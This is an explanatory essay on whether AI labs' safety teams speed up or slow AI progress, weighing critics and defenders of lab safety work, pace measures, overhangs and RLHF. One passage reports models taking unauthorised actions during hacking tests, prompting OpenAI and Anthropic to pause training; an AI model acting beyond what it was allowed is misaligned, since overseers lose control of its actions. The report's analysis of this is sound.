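# Do AI labs' safety teams speed up or slow down AI progress?

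## What lab safety teams do and how a change of pace is measured

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Each has a safety team, whose main task is to reduce harm from the company's models. Safety staff work on the same models as capability researchers, who try to make models able to do more, and the two groups often use the same methods. A safety team can therefore change how fast AI improves without meaning to. It may speed up progress if its techniques make models more useful or its presence attracts money and talent. It may also slow progress by using staff and computing power or by holding back a launch. People disagree about which effect is larger and whether either is significant.

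The question often comes up when somebody is choosing a job. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably hasten very powerful AI. It makes a partial exception for safety roles, some of which it thinks could even slow it down. Robert O'Callahan left a Google DeepMind team that was designing faster AI chips because he thought AI was "already progressing too fast", according to a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Someone with an offer from a safety team may be less sure than O'Callahan was about whether the work would speed AI up or slow it down.

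Halt advocates, who want enforceable agreements or laws to stop further frontier development, ask whether safety teams speed up AI because a team that did would be part of what they oppose. Labs face a version of this question whenever they plan, because they have to divide researchers and computing power between safety and everything else. OpenAI has begun publishing figures on the speed of its own research, and its *Research acceleration* argues that labs should be required to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

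### The work and the people who do it

Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour to match what its makers and users intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers typically collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and use those choices to train the model to produce answers people rate highly. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a network to find out how it reaches its answers. They might look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false statements, then check whether suppressing it changes what the model writes.

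Other staff test for dangerous capabilities. Before a release, they might give a model a series of hacking exercises and see how many it completes unaided. These tests can no longer detect improvement once models score near the maximum. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on all of the company's cyber evaluations. Safeguards staff protect a model once customers are using it, for instance by building a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. Security staff try to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, partly by limiting which employees and machines can copy them.

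Labs train AI models in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and gains most of its general knowledge. In post-training, the lab trains it further on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions, works through hard questions and declines some requests. Alignment training happens mostly in post-training, as does much of the work that turns the network into a product.

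When 80,000 Hours revised its guide in August 2024, it judged that larger models, more data and better algorithms drove progress, and that post-training contributed less directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a post-training method, has since driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is therefore harder now to assume that safety staff who work on post-training are far removed from the work that most drives progress.

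The best public count of safety staff at AI labs comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026 that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The labs would not give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees.

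Anthropic accounted for 119 of them. That would be about 4% of its workforce, which Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information, puts at roughly 3,000 employees in May 2026. The only available figure for OpenAI is second-hand. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Subtracting these three labs' figures from the total leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind.

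These figures could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, which raises the total, but it will have missed people whose public profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams. The counts also depend on who is defined as safety staff. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted only technical safety researchers and found 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of about 620 worldwide. Glass.ai's figure for OpenAI is about 13 times as high.

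The March count is probably out of date as well. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as it hired new researchers and existing ones moved into this work. Chan and colleagues recommend that labs track researcher headcount by team, and note that human-resources departments already hold most of the records. The labs could therefore resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort.

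### What counts as a change of pace

Pace is how fast the most capable models improve. One can state it as a rate, or as the date at which some capability arrives, and the two are easy to convert. If research runs faster by a fraction *r* for *T* days, it ends up where it would otherwise have been *r × T* days later. Take a speed-up of 0.3% that lasts four years:

0.003 × 1,461 days ≈ 4.4 days

A milestone at the end of those four years arrives about four days early. Over the same period, a speed-up of about 2% would gain a month, and one of 10% would gain nearly five months.

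The conversion holds even when progress is accelerating, as long as each step depends on the research already done. It overstates the gain when progress depends on something scheduled independently of the research. For example, if a new data centre opens in June, researchers who finish their preparations four days early may still have to wait for it.

A pause delays progress without necessarily changing its rate afterwards. If a lab stops training for two weeks, its next model arrives at most two weeks later. The lasting delay may be shorter, because chips and untested ideas accumulate during the pause. This unused potential, called an overhang, lets the lab catch up quickly once it resumes.

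METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. The estimate covers only one company and depends on models the public cannot use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

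The frontier, by contrast, moves only when the best model anywhere improves. A lab in third place can double its speed for a year without moving the frontier. A leading lab may also gain at its rivals' expense, because the companies compete for limited chips, talent and investment, as an 80,000 Hours guide notes. According to the same guide, progress at one lab may instead speed up the others by provoking them to race or by leaking to them. Evidence that a safety team helped its own lab is therefore weak evidence about AI progress as a whole unless we also know what happened at the other labs.

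Many arguments in this area also compare a gross effect with a net one. Suppose a safety team invents a technique that brings the next generation of models forward by 20 days, which is the gross effect. Suppose also that the team's tests delay launches by 10 days, and that without the team, the company's product staff would have found the same technique 15 days later. The team then accounts for only 15 of the 20 days, and the net effect is a gain of 5 days. If the tests added another week of delay, or the product staff would have found the technique a week sooner, the net effect would be a delay of 2 days. The result depends mostly on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the team, which nobody observes.

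For a person weighing a job offer, the relevant quantity is the even smaller effect of one researcher. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours, writing about capability jobs, started from the roughly 6,000 authors at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference. One more researcher increases that number by about 1/6,000. If progress rose in proportion to headcount, four years of that person's work would bring a milestone forward by about six hours.

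The estimate is crude, because most of those authors did not work at a frontier lab, and a hire at one presumably has a larger effect. The adviser also said that the argument does not extend to big actors such as whole labs, and it does not extend to whole safety teams either. Most of a team's effect may come from one method that a few people worked out. In that case, the hundredth hire has almost no effect even though the team as a whole has had a large one. Dividing the team's total effect by its headcount would then understate the effect of the people who worked out the method and overstate that of the new hire.

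### Two measures of pace

METR's time horizon is the better known of the two measures in common use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon has been doubling about every four months.

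*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers models' ability to do AI research. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on the judgment tasks. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America.

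Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that projections from the time horizon greatly overstate what AI does in real research. OpenAI's figures provide some support for this. In October 2026, its agents independently completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those figures suggest a 50% horizon of around three hours or less, well below 16. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models improve.

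The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, produces it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The successors to the first two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, have since taken the top two places.

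Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, using an internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

A single index score leaves out a lot. On software engineering alone, Lee reports a score of 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two index leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks or when the questions appear in their training data.

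Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170, so "twice as fast" means twice as fast on a particular scale. Stating an effect in days avoids some of this problem, because people only have to agree on when a given level was reached.

Either way, the example of 0.3% would not show up in Epoch's published scores, which are whole numbers. At 14 points a year, a full point takes 26 days, so 4.4 days of progress is about a sixth of a point. The two estimates of the yearly rate, 14 and 16.4 points, differ by 17%, far more than 0.3%.

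The time horizon is no more precise. If it doubles every four months, 4.4 days of progress lengthens it by about 2.5%, or 24 minutes on a 16-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is almost five months of progress at the current rate.

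Better measurement would only partly help, because there is no AI industry without safety teams to compare with ours. Even when a speed-up is large, its cause is hard to identify. METR could only guess that perhaps 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic was due to AI itself. To estimate the overall effect of safety teams, researchers have to estimate each way the teams might affect progress and combine the results.

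### Pace and risk

Measuring how much safety teams change the pace of AI progress would not settle whether they make AI more or less dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks much alignment research speeds up AI but still lowers the risk on balance, because the gain in control outweighs the lost time. It also mentions that an unusually careful company, if one exists, could reduce the danger by staying ahead of careless ones.

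A slower pace is not automatically safer, because if chips keep piling up during a delay, progress may later come in a rush, when systems are more powerful and people have less time to study them. Chan and colleagues add that a faster pace could do good if it brought defences forward more than the capabilities they have to counter. But they suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because its progress is harder to measure.

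## The case that safety teams speed up AI progress

Critics of lab safety teams argue that safety work makes AI more profitable and easier for the public to accept, and that labs use these gains to build more powerful models sooner. For example, a chatbot that insults its users is hard to sell, so training it to be polite also makes it a better product.

### Safety that customers pay for

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that newspapers would still treat AI as a minor story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, and few customers, investors or governments want an AI model that behaves unpredictably.

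Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work brings dangerous AI closer by making AI easier to commercialise. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever used it. A cult might ask it to design a virus, for example. Alignment can make one company's model refuse, but other developers can build models that comply. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to satisfy customers, governments and the press, and spend more on it as they grow. His main example is RLHF, which he credits with making ChatGPT polite enough to succeed and so helping to start a heavily funded race.

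Partial progress on alignment may create the strongest incentive to deploy a system. David Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A company has little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. Once alignment improves somewhat, the system can do many useful things, but not reliably, and the company has a huge incentive to release it.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues more generally that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment until the safety problems they can easily understand are solved. Other problems are too obscure to delay deployment. Solving an easily understood problem therefore brings deployment forward, much as capability research does, and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

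This argument works only if leaders delay deployment over unsolved safety problems. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. Another commenter thought OpenAI and xAI were releasing models regardless of most alignment concerns, except perhaps those that caused bad publicity. Dai replied to a similar objection that the argument could be limited to problems that do delay deployment. That version is easier to defend but covers less of what safety teams do.

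Recent events give the narrower version some support. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during hacking tests. Staff who fix such a problem let training resume. However, if the safety team also found the problem and persuaded management to stop, the fix only ends a delay that the team caused.

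### Safety work inside a lab

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, the campaigner Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Engineers can use methods for inspecting and aligning models to turn those models into products. Research on dangerous capabilities can also give colleagues ideas for building them.

He next argues that competition pushes labs towards commercial work, citing DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable. Managers can tell safety researchers to join that work, he says, and those who refuse risk dismissal.

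The evidence that labs move safety staff onto product work is weak. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing Gemini for launch, but he said he could not confirm it and asked readers to check. The mergers and investor pitches show that the labs were under commercial pressure, but not that safety staff changed jobs. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show some of its existing researchers moving in the opposite direction, into safety work.

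Ellen also accuses the labs of "safety-washing". He says that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and market their products. In an email to 80,000 Hours, he complained that its job board descriptions made the companies look more careful than their conduct justified. 80,000 Hours replied that it did not think safety research at these labs was net harmful, and that even some non-safety jobs there could be the best step for some readers.

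Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a conclusion similar to Ellen's in June 2025. When software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab, he always says no. He argues that the vast majority of safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling" and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved.

Rogero gives several examples of how safety work could enable scaling:

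- RLHF was a breakthrough for marketable chatbots.
- Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise work they cannot easily check themselves, relies on building AI as good as human researchers.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities give engineers a score to improve.
- Interpretability research might reveal ways to make models more efficient.

Of these examples, only RLHF clearly shows this already happening on a large scale. The examples about tests and interpretability describe what labs could do with the research, and Rogero gives no estimate of how often they do it. He credits the labs with valuable safety research, but he expects a lab to use any finding that can advance capabilities, because far more of its people work on capabilities than on safety.

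Safety work may make a lab's staff feel justified in continuing to scale. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Nolan, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they expected no rival to act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, also said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Employees may find that reasoning more convincing when they see a serious safety effort at their own lab.

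Coxon also argued in his posts that rushing to solve alignment inside a private company requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, according to the translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He was objecting to the labs' strategy and did not claim that safety teams had accelerated research. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors.

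### The argument in four premises

The critics emphasise different effects, but their arguments fit together:

1. Safety work removes obstacles to selling and deploying models.
2. It gives the lab a reputation for care, which helps it to recruit, raise money and influence politicians.
3. It occupies people who might otherwise oppose the lab.
4. The lab turns these advantages into faster scaling.

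If all four claims are true, the work of safety teams speeds up AI progress. The claims are empirical, and each implies a prediction.

If safety work removes commercial obstacles, sales should rise after a lab fixes a particular kind of bad behaviour, and labs should pay for such fixes even when nobody there worries about catastrophe. The second prediction is a problem for the critics, because it suggests that product staff would do much of the same work without a safety team. xAI won its Pentagon contract even though it had only two or three safety staff, by the second-hand count given earlier.

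If a reputation for safety helps labs recruit capability researchers, those researchers should mention safety when they explain why they joined. Coxon may be an example. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says he chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, though this is a single report about one person. Such a reputation can also backfire. His posts about leaving drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint.

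If safety jobs keep opponents quiet, people in those jobs should speak out less than outsiders who hold the same views. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argue that staff who keep their concerns private make it harder for everyone to learn how widespread those concerns are. Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, are exceptions, since both publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning while employed there. A commenter on the post doubted that silence was a major obstacle to a ban, because he thought a ban was politically infeasible anyway.

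The final premise is that labs will spend most of their extra money on computing power and capability research. The estimate that safety staff make up about 3.4% of the workforce is consistent with this, although it does not show how a lab spends each additional dollar. When chips are scarce, extra money may do little to speed up progress, because labs bidding for the same supply mostly drive up the price. Ellen suggests that this demand then leads chipmakers to expand production, in which case the money does speed up progress, but after a delay.

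Safety work can speed up AI progress even if a lab does not choose to use the benefits that way. If an interpretability researcher finds a way to train models more efficiently, the discovery helps capability research directly. If having a safety team means fewer people campaign against a lab, the lab may avoid restrictions that would have slowed it down.

Someone could accept all four premises and still think, as 80,000 Hours does, that much alignment research is worth the lost time. The critics value the research less, for different reasons. Ellen thinks general methods of control cannot keep up with increasingly complex models. Rogero thinks labs are neglecting the hard problems, and Nielsen thinks even well-controlled AI would put too much destructive power in people's hands.

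### How much of the argument has to be true

The first three premises describe separate ways to speed up AI, so the conclusion can hold even if some of them are false. Suppose that better techniques bring the next generation of models forward by 20 days, a good reputation by 3 days and a lack of opposition by 1 day. Safety testing and other delays set the models back by 10 days. The net gain is then 14 days. If reputation and opposition had no effect, the gain would still be 10 days.

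The argument is easier to refute if the effects are of similar size. If each saves 4 days, the three together outweigh the 10-day delay by only 2 days, and disproving any one of them turns that gain into a 2-day loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why the critics rely so heavily on RLHF. If its effect was large enough, their argument holds even if they are wrong about much else.

Nielsen, one of the critics, weakens his own case by saying that the market will probably always supply plenty of alignment work. If so, one more alignment researcher should make little difference to the pace of AI progress, because a company would have paid someone else to do the job. That makes it harder to argue that each alignment researcher brings superintelligence noticeably closer. His career advice could still be right, since work that nobody else will fund may do more good.

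Rogero argues that safety staff cannot slow AI from inside a lab because the most reckless company sets the pace. If so, a safety team at a more careful company can also do little to speed up the frontier, unless its work speeds up rivals too.

Ellen partly avoids the problem of replacement by considering a whole community instead of one applicant. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, the labs would lose an endorsement, and many people would recognise that they might need to restrict the labs. He would rather see less talented, less reputable-looking people take the jobs. His argument therefore depends more on the labs' reputation and opposition to them than on what any one researcher produces.

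### Lab safety work and alignment work in general

The critics disagree about which safety work people should avoid.

| Critic | Work they object to | Work they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen | Technical safety research at frontier labs | Whistleblowing and efforts to restrict the labs |
| Rogero | Most safety research at frontier labs | AI policy, or safety research at outside organisations |
| Nielsen | Most alignment work, wherever it happens | Governance, slowing AI down and defences across society |
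| Dai | Solving problems that leaders already understand | Making obscure problems easier to understand |

Rogero recommends outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research to people who want to use their machine learning skills. MIRI itself has moved further from alignment research. It parted ways with its Agent Foundations research team (MIRI, 2024), and its later fundraising appeal lists technical governance and a book as its recent work.

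Whether moving outside a lab helps depends on which effect matters most. Labs can use a published technique whoever invented it, so researchers who fear creating another RLHF gain little by changing employers. Nielsen's broader objection addresses that risk more consistently. If reputation matters most, the employer matters far more, because an outside researcher doesn't make a lab's own workforce look more careful, though an independent group that tests a lab's models may reassure the lab's customers.

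Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. Nielsen proposes judging individual projects by whether they make AI companies more powerful or build capacity elsewhere in society. He agrees that safe superintelligence would need alignment, but compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but not enough to reach the Olympics.

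Dai cares more about the problem a researcher works on than about who employs them. He felt uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter suggested that Carlsmith could use the job to make obscure problems clear to Anthropic's staff, and Dai said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of that.

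## The case that the speed-up is small or that safety teams slow progress

People who disagree with these critics make two easily confused claims, that safety teams speed AI up by only days or weeks and that they slow it down. Both can be true of the same team, which might invent a mildly useful technique and also delay a launch. But supporting the first claim requires showing that safety staff add little to capability, while supporting the second requires pointing to something they stopped or delayed.

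### A small share of the field

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and gave a general reason to doubt that safety research speeds up AI much. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to make AI progress faster, and each extra person in their area adds less than the one before. Any capability gains they produce should therefore be a small part of total progress. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this argument, but he thought most safety people who argued the opposite had not looked at the details realistically.

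In the Glass.ai headcount, 3.4% of lab employees work on safety, which allows a rough estimate of their effect on progress. If they added as much to capability per person as everyone else, losing their contribution would set progress back by 3.4%, or about 50 days over four years. If they added a tenth as much, the delay would be 5 days. Diminishing returns shrink both figures. For example, if progress rises with the square root of the number of people working on it, the delays are about half as long.

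However, the 3.4% is a share of all employees, including sales and legal staff, and the estimate should use a share of researchers. If only a third of employees do research, safety staff are equivalent to about 10% of the researchers, and all of these figures roughly triple. Christiano would probably lower them again. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he pointed out that progress also depends on better chips, funding, customer demand and the time it takes to train new scientists, so researchers account for only part of it.

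Safety researchers rarely aim to speed up AI, but they often aim to make it more useful. Christiano wrote that his team refined RLHF until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then started applying it to products. He also argued that a safety community that avoided all useful work would be bad at putting its ideas into practice. A commenter on his post thought the bigger harm came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all.

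Diminishing returns are strongest where many people already work on the same thing. Christiano thought in 2023 that the people scaling up AI were pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would achieve little. RLHF was more neglected when he started working on it. He recalls that, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. A few people in a neglected area can have a disproportionate effect because nobody else has done the easy work yet.

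### Whether one result could outweigh the rest

Christiano's argument relies on the average contribution, which can be misleading. If 99 of 100 safety projects each brought a milestone forward by an hour and the other brought it forward by 20 days, the total would be about 24 days. But anyone who looked at a few typical projects would conclude that safety work has almost no effect on pace.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that a few AI products have far larger effects than the rest, so people are likely to underestimate the effect of the most successful one. He had in mind ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

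Christiano replied that investment in AI has many causes, including decisions at Google and the surprising success of transformers, the network design behind modern language models. If each cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there actually was.

A later comment in the thread showed that this reply was too strong. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 such causes could each account for a swing of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². One product can therefore have a large effect even if many other causes do too. Another commenter noted that credit can overlap. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, the company's whole success depends on each of them.

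Christiano thought his underlying disagreement with Habryka was about how technology develops. He expected fundamentals, such as computing power and funding, to matter most, so he thought somebody would soon have closed the gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do, even without ChatGPT. He thought Habryka gave more weight to chance events. In Habryka's view, a single technique at the right moment could change the pace for everyone.

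The small-numbers argument is a reasonable starting point for judging safety projects that nobody has studied. It cannot show that RLHF had a small effect, because RLHF is the sort of case that Christiano said could be an exception. His guess that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days depends on the details of the RLHF case.

### Safety staff as a brake

80,000 Hours considers some safety roles less likely than most lab jobs to speed up AI, and in some cases able to slow it down. These include alignment and interpretability research, writing the rules for releasing models, and protecting model weights from theft. 80,000 Hours based its guide partly on three surveys of people it considers experts, so its view is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Whether it holds also depends on what people do once they are hired, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants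 for safety roles to try out for other jobs.

Safety team members can slow their lab by arguing for caution, as well as by using staff and computing power or holding up releases. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees can become part of a company's "conscience" by discussing risks with colleagues, complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning. But it warns that these steps will often make no difference and may backfire. For example, someone who argues badly may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

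A safety team's influence over its lab can be fragile. OpenAI's superalignment team worked on controlling future AI systems. Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The resignations may have put public pressure on the company, but it also lost some of its strongest internal advocates for caution.

A written policy can outlast the people who argued for it, and rivals can copy it. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied further development to safety precautions, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks the following year. Such copying matters because one lab's caution does little to slow the frontier if its rivals carry on. But a policy slows progress only when a lab has to wait to comply with it, and a lab can weaken its own policy later.

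Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic, supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, including at individual companies. In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, he uses the term "burning a lead" for a company that is ahead slowing down to spend the time on safety without falling behind. The size of the lead limits how much this can slow the frontier. If a lab is one month ahead and its safety team delays it by three months, a rival takes the lead after one month, so the frontier is delayed by at most one month. Carlsmith's argument that companies should be able to slow down doesn't show that their safety teams already make them do so.

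Some people see a downside in any delay. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a safe superintelligence might have saved some of the people who die during each year of delay. Bostrom considers only people alive today and concludes that delays of more than a few years are generally not worth it. Carlsmith would accept longer delays because he gives more weight to future generations.

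### How much of a delay lasts

Even when a safety team delays its lab, the lab may later make up some of the lost time by using new chips and better methods that became available during the delay.

If a safety technique makes AI products successful sooner, companies also buy chips and make the easy improvements sooner, which leaves less room for rapid growth later. Christiano expected this effect to cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF to slow AI down.

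Christiano gave numbers for a related case, language model agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that each day of progress gained by improving agents now would slow later progress by half a day, but he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days.

Not every kind of early progress is offset by slower progress later. If everything that drives AI arrived a day early, powerful AI would also arrive a day early. Christiano expected the later slowdown to be largest in areas with little investment, where spending can grow quickly once people see the value, and smallest for improvements in chips. Buying more chips, by contrast, can lead to a slowdown. If labs buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year, but after that they have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more, and then for new factories.

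Whether a safety team speeds up or slows down AI overall can depend on how much of each effect lasts. Suppose a team's new technique saves 12 days and its tests cause a 10-day delay, so AI arrives 2 days sooner. If three-quarters of the saving later disappears but only half of the delay does, a saving of 3 days and a delay of 5 remain, and the team has slowed AI by 2 days. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real fractions.

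Catching up is easiest when a pause affects only one part of AI development. *We're not ready* considers a temporary ban on large training runs that still allows better algorithms, post-training and more chips. It warns that lifting such a ban could lead to "extraordinarily fast progress".

One commenter on a post about overhangs estimated that the first training run after a three-year pause could be effectively about 32,000 times larger than those before it. In this estimate, better chips would provide 64 times as much computing power for the same money, better algorithms would multiply that by 64 again, and labs would be willing to spend eight times as much.

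That estimate is probably too high. The figure for chips assumes three generations in three years, each four times better than the last, based on how fast two graphics cards run existing models. For algorithms, Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 23, and the total would fall to about 12,000. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause that leaves less computing power for experiments.

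The post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* challenges the assumption that everything else would continue as before if labs stopped large training runs. Labs' demand pays for much of the chip research, the chip factories and the people who enter the field. Without those runs, all of these would grow more slowly, and there would be less to catch up with. Commenters replied that chipmakers also sell to gamers and that companies would still need chips to run existing models. One thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem in place.

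OpenAI has argued that developing and deploying AI early gives society time to adapt and avoids a sudden jump later. 80,000 Hours responds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, weakened this argument by pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of computing power. Using today's chips sooner does not prevent a later jump if the company is also helping to create a much larger supply.

There is little historical evidence for a rapid catch-up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose rapidly for two years once drivers could get jet engines. Even then, it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Jet engines had kept improving in the meantime because air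 forces and airlines wanted them. By contrast, AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses, so AI Impacts expects a pause in AI to slow chip development too.

A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by how hard they are to improve, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the historical record is a poor guide to AI.

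It is also a poor guide to what safety teams do. The two outside interruptions that AI Impacts examined most closely were the Second World War, which halted progress in land speed records, and Prohibition. Both disrupted whole industries for years. A safety team is more likely to delay one lab by days or weeks, which is too short to put off investors, students or chipmakers. The lab's other researchers can also keep preparing the next model, so the lab should recover some of the lost time, but not all of it. If chips sit idle for two weeks, that computing time is lost, and any experiment that depends on the delayed run has to wait.

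### Acceleration as a price worth paying

Several defenders of safety work accept that it speeds up AI somewhat. Christiano thinks an extra day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will take the danger more seriously. If safety work takes away a day now but adds half a day later, he would consider the loss and gain roughly equal, without counting any benefit from the work itself.

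Carlsmith likewise thinks people worried about AI should not give up technical safety research to campaign only for a slowdown. He thinks better alignment methods would improve humanity's chances in many realistic situations, with or without a slowdown. Like the similar view of 80,000 Hours, this is a claim about risk, so someone could accept it and still agree with the critics that safety teams bring powerful AI closer.

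## How much training on human feedback sped up AI

Much of this disagreement is about RLHF. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, so it is more likely than any other safety technique to have changed the pace of AI. It is also one of the few whose effect anyone has estimated as a length of time. The estimates range from a few days to about four months, partly because they measure different things.

### How the training works

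After pre-training alone, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which often doesn't help the person who wrote it. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, as if continuing a list of writing exercises.

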